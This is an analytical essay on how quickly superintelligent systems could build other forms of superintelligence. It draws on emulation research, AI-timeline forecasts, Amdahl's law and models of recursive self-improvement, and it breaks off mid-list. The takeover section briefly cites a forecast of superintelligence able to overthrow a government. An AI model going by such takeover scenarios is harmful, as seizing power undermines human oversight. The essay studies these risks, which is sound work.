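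Expansion microscopy may provide a way to scan brains for emulation. Researchers embed brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until a light microscope can make out synapses, the connections between neurons. In one demonstration, a standard microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image the whole brain, but such microscopes are fairly cheap and engineers could make them much faster. The method can also show which proteins are present at a synapse, which electron microscopes reveal little about.

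**Tracing.** Software then has to follow each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. AI has shortened this step more than any other. In an early reconstruction of part of the fly brain, each neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. A later project with better automatic tracing needed 19 minutes of correction per neuron. Google's PATHFINDER system has since made correction 84 times as fast on good images of mouse tissue.

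Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the reconstruction of each neuron in the human tissue sample. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work, and an 84-fold improvement would still leave nearly two million, so AI would have to do almost all the checking. Data storage looks like a smaller problem, because one compression method shrinks the images up to 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction. That would reduce the data for a human brain to roughly 20 exabytes.

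*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports the largest map so far, which covers a male fly's complete central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *Cell* published the map in September 2026 after a decade of collaboration. Verifying and labelling a fly brain still takes years of human effort, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling the human brain as "out of reach".

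**Modelling.** A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, or how that strength changes as the animal learns. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet fully emulated the worm's nervous system. Researchers who stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time found that signals often didn't travel as the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

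Emulating the fly's brain has gone better. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from a fly's wiring and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections. Its predictions about feeding and grooming were right in 91% of 164 experimental tests. But the model's neurons don't fire until stimulated, and its connections never change. An emulation of a human brain whose connections never changed could hardly do research, because it would form no lasting memories of its work.

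To do better, scientists need recordings from living brains, which they can't speed up by thinking faster. Light microscopes can pick out single neurons in a mouse only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. In one study of surgical patients, a probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals and then predicting the activity of larger brains from their structure. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary data set that should help, because it combines the wiring and the electrical activity of the same zebrafish larva.

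The largest brain simulation in the table ran on about 14,000 graphics processors and was 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. To reach ten thousand times human speed, it would have to run between 650,000 and 1.2 million times faster. Computation per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a millionfold gain takes about 34 years. Cheaper computation might not be enough, because memory and the links between processors are now the main limits on simulating large brains. The first human emulation could therefore be slow and need much better hardware to become a speed superintelligence.

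### A fly in a virtual body

In March 2026, Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. To meet that schedule with electron microscopes, Eon would need at least 40 of the fastest machines for the imaging alone. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest: it describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and credits earlier brain maps and models by other researchers.

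*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a video is weak evidence and that the simulation seemed to lack a model of the nerve cord connecting a fly's brain to its legs. The new male map includes that cord, so later models could add it.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with an experiment. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how Brunton's team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until it could move, even though real worms have no legs. If training can make a worm's wiring operate a fly's body, lifelike movement doesn't show that a model has reproduced the animal's own brain. Testing a human emulation would raise a similar problem, because a system trained to talk like a particular person might pass a conversation test without reproducing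 how that person thinks.

### How much a clever builder could speed this up

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the present pace is a poor guide to how fast a determined superintelligence could progress. It could trace neurons without human help, design better microscopes and run thousands of them at once, and it might work out which biological details an emulation can leave out.

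A superintelligent AI trying to emulate a brain would still have to build the microscopes, prepare the tissue and wait for animals to learn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will accelerate mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and emulation involves both kinds of work. An AI that wanted a fast mind for some practical purpose would probably build another AI. It would have a reason to choose emulation, which would take longer, if it or its owners wanted to preserve particular people.

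### From emulations to AI

Going from emulations to AI looks easier, because emulated researchers could continue the work human researchers are already doing. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether people should promote emulation as a safer route to machine intelligence. He sees some advantages. People would understand emulations' abilities better than an AI's, and emulations would start out with human motives.

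He objects that a second transition, to more advanced AI, would probably follow, so the risk of going straight to AI should be compared with the combined risk of both transitions. For example, if emulations had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and the later transition to AI had a 20% chance, the combined risk would be 28%. Developing emulations first would be worthwhile only if going straight to AI were riskier than that.

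Emulations might make the second transition safer, since fast ones could put many years of thought into controlling AI before it arrived. But they could also spend that time building it, and competition between their owners would favour whoever built it first. Bostrom also warns that emulation research could lead to a new kind of AI before anyone had emulated a whole brain, if scientists used what they had learned about some of the brain's methods to build one. He thinks such an AI could be especially unsafe.

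In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems", that typically think about a thousand times faster than people. Owners could copy trained workers as fast as factories could supply hardware, so Hanson expects this economy to double every month or so. He suggests that the era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

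Hanson doesn't say that AI would necessarily end the era. He was sceptical about other routes to human-level AI, calculating from experts' accounts of past progress that they might take two to four centuries. Progress since 2016 has been far quicker than that. But even on his figures, researchers working a thousand times faster could do two to four centuries of work in about two to five months, if it consisted only of thinking.

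The growth rate is harder to believe. An em economy that doubles every month needs hardware that doubles about as fast, but Davidson and colleagues think it would take about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. Over one to two years, monthly doubling would multiply the hardware by between 4,000 and 17 million, while yearly doubling would multiply it by only two to four. With hardware growing that slowly, ems might still design an AI quickly, but they would have to train it on chips they could otherwise use to run themselves.

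## What "faster than humans" compares

According to Bostrom, present humans may have the same indirect reach as the three forms of superintelligence, but any of those forms could build the other two sooner than humans could build even one. He gives no figures for how long either would take. The answer depends heavily on the date from which one counts and on how much of the work is waiting.

### The inequality

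Let T(B, Y, *s*) be the time that a builder B needs to build a system Y from a starting point *s* (its initial knowledge, tools, hardware and money). Take two different forms of superintelligence, X and Y, and let H be humanity. If X starts from *s* and humans start from *h*, the claim is:

T(X, Y, *s*) < T(H, any form, *h*)

The right-hand side is the human baseline. Humans can pick whichever form is easiest for them, but X may have to build a form that is hard for it. Each of the three forms could build either of the other two, which makes six possible constructions. On the strictest reading, the slowest of the six must take less time than the humans' quickest. If a fast mind needed five years to build a clever one, and humans needed four years to assemble a collective, the claim would be false even if the other five took a week each.

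Bostrom writes only that each form could create "other forms", which might mean just one other form. That reading is much easier to satisfy, since a digital mind with enough hardware could copy itself into a collective within days.

### A better intellect or a better start

A superintelligence would start with what was used to build it, including chips, data and training methods, and with the knowledge that such a system is possible. Part of its lead over humans in building another would come from this starting point rather than its intellect. To separate the two, we can ask how long humans would need to build another from the same starting point without the superintelligence's help.

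Here is an example with invented figures. Humans in 2014 would have needed 20 years to build any superintelligence. A fast mind needs 2 years to build a clever one. Humans who had everything the fast mind started with would need 8 years to build the same clever mind. The fast mind then beats the human baseline by a factor of ten. The better start accounts for a factor of 2.5 (20 divided by 8), and the better intellect for a factor of 4 (8 divided by 2). In symbols:

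T(H, any form, *h*) / T(X, Y, *s*) = [T(H, any form, *h*) / T(H, Y, *s*)] × [T(H, Y, *s*) / T(X, Y, *s*)]

The first factor on the right can be less than 1, because Y may be much harder to build than the easiest form.

Bostrom discusses the inheritance in his next chapter, though he doesn't connect it with the claim on page 58. He calls one part of it a *hardware overhang*: by the time someone writes human-level software, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. Another part is a *content overhang*, which is ready-made material such as the internet. He imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but gets through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. The example is dated because language models are now trained on much of the internet, so no such library is left for them to read afterwards. But they still benefit from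 centuries of writing they didn't have to produce.

Sometimes the better starting point accounts for the entire speed advantage. A developer that has just trained a clever model can make a collective by running copies of it, and an employee can start those copies just as well as the model can.

MegaEarth is the opposite case. It has only Earth's technology, so its lead must come almost entirely from its population, which is a million times larger. It could run Earth's whole research programme a million times over, with variations, so it should build any given form at least as quickly as Earth would. This doesn't guarantee the inequality, because the easiest form for Earth to build might be a large collective, which MegaEarth already is, and the remaining forms might be much harder.

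For AI, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long humans would need to get from a "superhuman coder" to each later milestone. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress. A superhuman coder is an AI that outdoes the best human engineer at all the coding in AI research. The estimates assume that people could not use that AI in their research and had no additional hardware. The table compares the median estimates with the time between the milestones when AIs do much of the research.

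| Step | People alone | With AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | No time at all (15% chance), otherwise 4 years | About 4 months |
| From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | About 4 months |
| From superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 years | About 5 months |

A superhuman AI researcher does the work of the best human researcher 30 times faster and in many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human. Going from the first to the second is therefore close to the step that matters most for Bostrom's claim, in which many fast minds build a cleverer one. On these figures, AIs would complete that step about 57 times as fast as people starting from the same point, so most of their lead would come from intellect.

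The figures are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step and acknowledge that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Later that year, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

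### When the clock starts

Bostrom's "present starting point" was 2014, the year he published the book. A few pages later, he similarly measures AI against the abilities of a typical adult in 2014 and keeps that standard fixed even if people become more capable. If the same date applies here, the human baseline is already more than twelve years and will keep growing until a system meets his definition of superintelligence, assuming none has yet.

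Probably no superintelligent system exists yet. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) observes that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as the podcaster's video editor. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires vastly better performance across many very general domains, and the 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof worked in only one, mathematics. If those agents do count as a collective superintelligence, the human time to compare against is about twelve years.

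The baseline also sets the superintelligence's deadline. If humans start at time *a* and finish the first superintelligence at time *b*, they take *b* − *a*, so the new system must build another form before 2*b* − *a* to be faster. Suppose the first superintelligence arrives in December 2029. If we count from December 2014, humans took 15 years, and the next form must arrive before December 2044. If we count from December 2026, they took three years, and it must arrive before December 2032.

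If "present" always means today, the baseline shrinks as the first superintelligence approaches. The day before it arrives, humans need only one more day, and hardly any builder could beat that. A claim with a moving start date will therefore eventually become false, almost regardless of what superintelligences can do. A fixed start date avoids this problem, but the choice of date is somewhat arbitrary. If the count starts in 1956, when AI research became a field of its own, the baseline is already 70 years.

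Changing the start date of the comparison can also change the threshold for superintelligence. Bostrom ties the threshold for collective superintelligence to what organisations could do in the early twenty-first century. The world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and he suggests that humanity could already count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of that time. A comparison that starts in 2026 should keep the early twenty-first-century threshold. Otherwise, humans would have to reach a threshold that rises as their own AI systems improve.

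### Forecasts of the baseline

When Bostrom wrote the book, most experts expected the first superintelligence to be decades away. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 responses, about two-thirds from people who had attended conferences the two had organised or hosted. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075.

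Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median probability was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Leading authors in the field were more cautious, with medians of 5% and 50%. Together, the answers suggest a baseline of very roughly 26 to 56 years from 2014. Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever they are made, and their own survey's median of 2040 was 27 years ahead.

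Some forecasters now expect superintelligence much sooner. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. His forecast changed in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He argues that AI research suits today's systems even better than mathematics does, because developers mostly want methods that measurably work and don't need a new theory to explain them.

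Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that AIs with a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed data could keep making large improvements to AI for long enough to produce such an explosion. His median date for full automation is 2040.

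| Forecast | Date | Time from 2014 | Time from December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom: median date for a 50% chance of AI that can do most professions | 2040 | 26 years | About 13 years |
| Patel: AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Up to 16 years | Up to about 3 years |
| Erdil: median date for full automation | 2040 | 26 years | About 13 years |

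None of these events is exactly the arrival of a superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Patel's comes close, because an AI that matched every expert and ran orders of magnitude faster than a human would count as a speed superintelligence. Erdil's median is the same as the old survey's, although full automation requires more than the ability to do most professions.

The baseline from December 2026 could also be very short. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If that happened, the new system would have less than a year to build another form.

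### Whether humans with AI still count as humans

These recent forecasts assume that AI will do much of the research. Patel expects that automated AI research could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. Without that help, humans would presumably take much longer, so it would be easier for superintelligent systems to be faster.

Existing AI systems seem to belong on the human side of the comparison, because a starting point includes tools. Bostrom allows his typical adult the technological aids available in developed countries, which would mean search engines in 2014 and GPT-6 in December 2026. It is harder to decide whether humans should also get the better AI systems that appear while they work, since by the end of the project they might be working with an AI that was nearly superintelligent.

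Kokotajlo and Lifland's measure of AI's contribution compares a project that uses AI with one that can't use any AI from after 2024. This shows how much AI adds, but the second project is hypothetical, so nobody can observe how long it would take.

Another option is to stop counting a project as human once AI does most of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines a point of parity, at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. Bostrom describes a similar point, the *crossover*, after which most of a system's further improvement comes from its own actions. If either point comes before the first superintelligence, AI finishes a project that humans started.

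It seems fairest to apply the same rule to humans and superintelligences. Indirect reach lets a superintelligence build better systems and use them to build still better ones. If the comparison doesn't let humans do the same, it favours the superintelligence from the outset. Under the same rule, the human baseline is the time until the first superintelligence arrives, however much AI contributes. Estimates for people working alone are still useful, because they help to separate the effect of a superintelligence's intellect from the effect of its better starting point.

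### Amdahl's law

A builder that thinks very fast may still finish a project only a little sooner, because thinking is just part of the work. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about how much a program gains from additional processors.

Suppose a project takes a time T. A builder can do a share *p* of it N times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The faster part now takes *p*T/N and the rest takes (1 − *p*)T. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

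S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/N)

As N grows, *p*/N approaches zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). If the builder can accelerate 80% of the work, the project can go at most five times faster.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people who work with AI agents. The agents can share out the routine tasks, but people still have to think through whatever is new, which limits the speedup. Gustafson's law describes a more optimistic way to use the agents, where people take on more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. This would help a superintelligence try many designs for a new mind, but the first successful design would still have to go through every slow step.

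A hypothetical project to build a clever mind would take humans ten years from the starting point that a fast mind inherits: six years of thinking, three of computer experiments and one of construction. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster would do the six years of thinking in about two days. The table compares the totals with human baselines of twelve years and three years.

| Builder | Thinking | Experiments | Construction | Total | Beats 12 years? | Beats 3 years? |
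| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans with the fast mind's starting point | 6 years | 3 years | 1 year | 10 years | Yes | No |
| Fast mind | 2 days | 3 years | 1 year | About 4 years | Yes | No |
| Fast mind that needs half the experiments | 2 days | 1.5 years | 1 year | About 2.5 years | Yes | Yes |

If the baseline is twelve years, the better start alone makes the claim true, even if the fast mind thinks no faster than a person. With a baseline of three years, the fast mind has to save time on experiments as well as think faster.

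Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. Thinking at ten times human speed would shorten the project to 4.6 years. Increasing that to 1,000 times would save only another seven months, and increasing it to a million times would save about two more days.

The example also assumes that thinking, experiments and construction happen one after another. If humans could do half of their thinking while the experiments ran, they would finish in seven years and the fast mind would still need four, so thinking faster would make the project less than twice as fast.

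Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for such delays. They guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold but the software side of AI research only about fivefold, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If faster coding were the only gain, a fivefold speed-up would require coding to make up about 81% of the original time, by Amdahl's law. But they also expect gains from prioritizing projects more flexibly.

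### Which waits a better mind can shorten

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI research includes many kinds of work and that the kinds AI speeds up least will limit overall progress. In the comments, its author imagines 200 activities, where AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most a hundred times faster.

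One reader replied that an AI better than the best human researchers at everything would have no such weak spots. The essay's author conceded that this part of the argument rested on a misunderstanding of the *AI 2027* milestones. The reader thought the real limit was computing power for experiments, and that better judgement could do much to overcome it. The reader estimated that the best employees of AI companies get about ten times as much out of the same computing power as the median employee, so an AI two such tenfold gaps above the best employees would get a hundred times as much as they do.

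Nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far beyond the human range. If it did, the three years of experiments in the hypothetical project would shrink to 11 days. The whole project would then take a little over a year, nearly all of it spent on construction.

Better judgement saves time by reducing the number of experiments a builder has to run. Suppose each experiment takes a month and one idea in ten works. A builder that tests one idea at a time will need ten months on average to find one that works. If it can choose ideas so that half of them work, it will need two months on average. But it will always need at least a month, because it has to run at least one experiment.

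With ten times the hardware, a collective could run ten of the original experiments at once and would have about a 65% chance of finding a good idea in the first month. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed has a different advantage. It does nearly three years of thinking each day, so it can study every result at length before deciding what to test next. Genewein and colleagues agree that more capable AI may need fewer experiments because it starts from better hypotheses, but they also expect experiments to become larger as research advances, which would offset some of that reduction. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that a lot depends on whether small experiments can stand in for the largest ones.

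Some delays are physical, and greater intelligence can't remove them entirely. Genewein and colleagues mention the rates of chemical reactions and the speed at which machines can move heavy objects. Simulation often can't replace the real event, because systems such as weather and new organisms are too complex to simulate precisely for long. A builder studying how a brain changes over a year of learning may have to observe one for that year.

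Distance also causes delays. Bostrom calculates that to a mind running a million times faster than a human's, sending itself around the world as data would feel about as long as a flight does to a person today. A fast mind would therefore want its laboratory nearby. He suggests that it might use extremely small tools, because they can move faster than large ones. Such tools would help more with assembling molecules than with building a factory.

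Other delays depend on present methods and could become much shorter. A developer can rent computers instead of waiting for its own to arrive. Building a chip factory takes years today, but Bostrom expects superintelligence to transform manufacturing and radically reduce such delays. That may well be right in the long run, but the first superintelligence would still have to order its first new machines from existing factories.

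Amdahl's law also assumes that the builder carries out the same steps as before, only faster. Another reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that people learned to fly by building aeroplanes, not by speeding up the evolution of birds. That method did not require waiting for generations of animals. A superintelligence could likewise avoid a slow step by choosing a different design. In the invented project, a fast mind that found a design that runs on existing chips might save the whole year of construction, far more than it could save by thinking faster.

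## How far automated AI research speeds up AI

AI systems already help people build better AI systems, and this is the only case of bootstrapping that anyone can measure. These systems are not superintelligent, people still do much of the work, and the product is usually an improved version of the same kind of system. The measurements are therefore mainly evidence about Bostrom's claim about speed, and much weaker evidence about whether one form of superintelligence could build a different form.

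### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's model of how machine intelligence grows is a single equation, which the 2014 reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If resistance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If resistance doubles whenever intelligence does, intelligence rises by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If resistance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

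Bostrom expects the effort to improve AI to increase once it reaches human level, because the achievement will attract money and researchers. He expects the AI eventually to pass the crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He finds resistance to improvement harder to judge. It seems high for organisations, since people put enormous effort into running them better and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. It might be low for AI if developers lack only one key insight or can buy more hardware. He concludes that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't rule out decades.

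The post's author was not convinced, and particularly doubted that an AI project would soon produce most of its own inputs. A tool creates strong feedback only if it does a large share of the work that goes into the next tool. For example, if Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, making Google's search engine 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, so they develop the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

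The equation is true by definition, and Bostrom had no way to measure either quantity in it. Later researchers replaced both quantities with things they could count.

### When progress accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the modern version with a toy model. All the researchers are AIs, each writes one paper a month, and the hardware never changes. The papers make the AIs more efficient, and each time efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AIs. But each doubling requires more papers than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The table compares a case in which the number of papers required triples with each doubling and one in which it rises by half.

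| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers, if the number triples | Time | Papers, if the number rises by half | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers triples, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. If the number of papers rises by half, progress accelerates so much that the model predicts infinitely many doublings within eight months. Real software would reach physical limits long before that.

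Eth and Davidson summarise this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 35% longer if *r* is 0.7 and 37% less time if *r* is 3.

Progress can be very fast even if *r* is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *r* is 0.7. Software then improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, and slows down after that. A value of *r* below 1 wouldn't refute Bostrom's claim, which requires superintelligences to be faster than humans but not to keep getting faster.

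Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the condition also assumes that hardware stays fixed and that only thinking drives progress. More hardware would make acceleration easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on growth in hardware as well as software. It puts the growth of human research effort below 5% a year and estimates that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort will start to grow at roughly the AI rate, whether or not better software alone could keep the loop going.

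### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over any research by comparing growth in a field's human workforce with growth in its software's capabilities. Epoch AI did this for image recognition from 2012 to 2022. Whenever the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. Plausible values ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true figure could be above or below 1. For other kinds of software, Epoch AI's central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems.

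Image recognition before 2022 is only indirect evidence about AI research done by AI, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the figure five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Resulting *r* |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training gives more capable models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
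| Fine-tuning, tools and other changes improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware on which easy gains are waiting | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and the downward ones cut it by 70%. Most are judgements, and making one or two of them slightly larger or smaller would change the final figure considerably. Davidson and Houlden therefore give *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and estimate a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first.

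Davidson and Houlden then simulate a developer that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This increases the amount of thinking 900-fold. In a simple economic model that they use as one guide, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Making each researcher 30 times faster helps considerably more, speeding progress up 5.5-fold. Together, the two changes speed it up about 15-fold. After looking at surveys and other estimates, they settle on an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

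How long the acceleration could last depends on how much software can improve. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, and Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will need 10²⁸ operations to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then allow a 10,000-fold improvement. They expect further gains, partly because people spend so little of their lives studying any one subject, but they call this part of the estimate guesswork. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten.

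AI can speed up its own development by improving software, helping to design chips, and earning money that pays for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these feedback loops in one model, where growth becomes explosive if their combined effect overcomes diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result suggests that growth would be extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

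### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth of this kind is very hard to sustain, partly because good ideas get harder to find. He relies on research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They calculated that sustaining the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

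The same history gives a high value of *r*. Research effort doubled just over four times, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If doubling the transistors had also doubled the supply of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without *r* falling below 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the two questions. Studies of software, and of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, find that the percentage rate of improvement falls over time when the number of researchers stays constant. Progress accelerates only if something else grows as the technology improves. AI might meet this condition, because better AI means more or better researchers.

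Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in performance, such as in chess ratings. But whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale. Each fixed gain on the Elo scale multiplies a player's odds of winning, so a rating that rises linearly can describe odds that grow exponentially. Neither chess ratings nor benchmark scores directly measure how much more research a better AI system gets done, which is what matters for AI research. Genewein and colleagues think capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially or at any rate in between as effective compute grows exponentially.

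They agree with Thorstad that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption. In finite systems, growth usually follows an S-shaped curve, which steepens for a while and then flattens. Nobody knows where the curve for AI research would flatten. If it flattened only after AI had become far more capable than people, Thorstad's objection to the infinite growth in the models would be correct but would make little difference to Bostrom's claim.

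A less familiar problem is that the models assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already a hundred million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. The estimates of *r* come from fields whose workforces grew at an ordinary human pace, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if the workforce grew a thousandfold in a year. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but perhaps a later one.

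### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI could supply much more research labor without any new chips, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor is a good substitute for computing power, a developer with many AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If the two are complements, the extra researchers will mostly wait for computing time.

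Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 1% compared with the price of computing. A developer that wants to keep its costs down will then use more computing power per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which this ratio increases. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The usual formula for research output with a constant σ is:

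F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking, and γ is the weight given to computing power. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how output changes when γ is one half, computing power stays fixed, and the amount of thinking rises or falls 1,000-fold.

| σ | 1,000 times more thinking | 1,000 times less thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
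| 0 | No faster | 1,000 times slower |
| 0.5 | Twice as fast | 500 times slower |
| 1 | 32 times faster | 32 times slower |
| 2.58 | 330 times faster | 3 times slower |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ from how much OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek increased their computing power per employee between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The estimate is 2.58, which means that thinking can replace computing power very well.

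They then changed one assumption and counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation itself became cheaper. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

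According to Whitfill and Wu, an explosion from software alone is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement to make later ones so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion unaided, which they consider unlikely. One of their two results puts σ above 1 and the other puts it below, so the results support opposite conclusions.

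The data are too limited to choose between them, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed much, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

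Researchers' opinions suggest that computing power matters less than a σ near zero would imply. AI researchers surveyed for *AI 2027* expected to make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. In a separate survey of five researchers, estimates of how much the 900-fold increase in thinking would speed up AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, though none of them had worked under such conditions.

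Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland tried to improve on direct guesses with a thought experiment about slow corporations. They compare three imaginary AI companies that can use the same total amount of computation:

- NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, ten million chips and a year to work.
- SlowCorp has 800 researchers and engineers, 500 million chips and one week.
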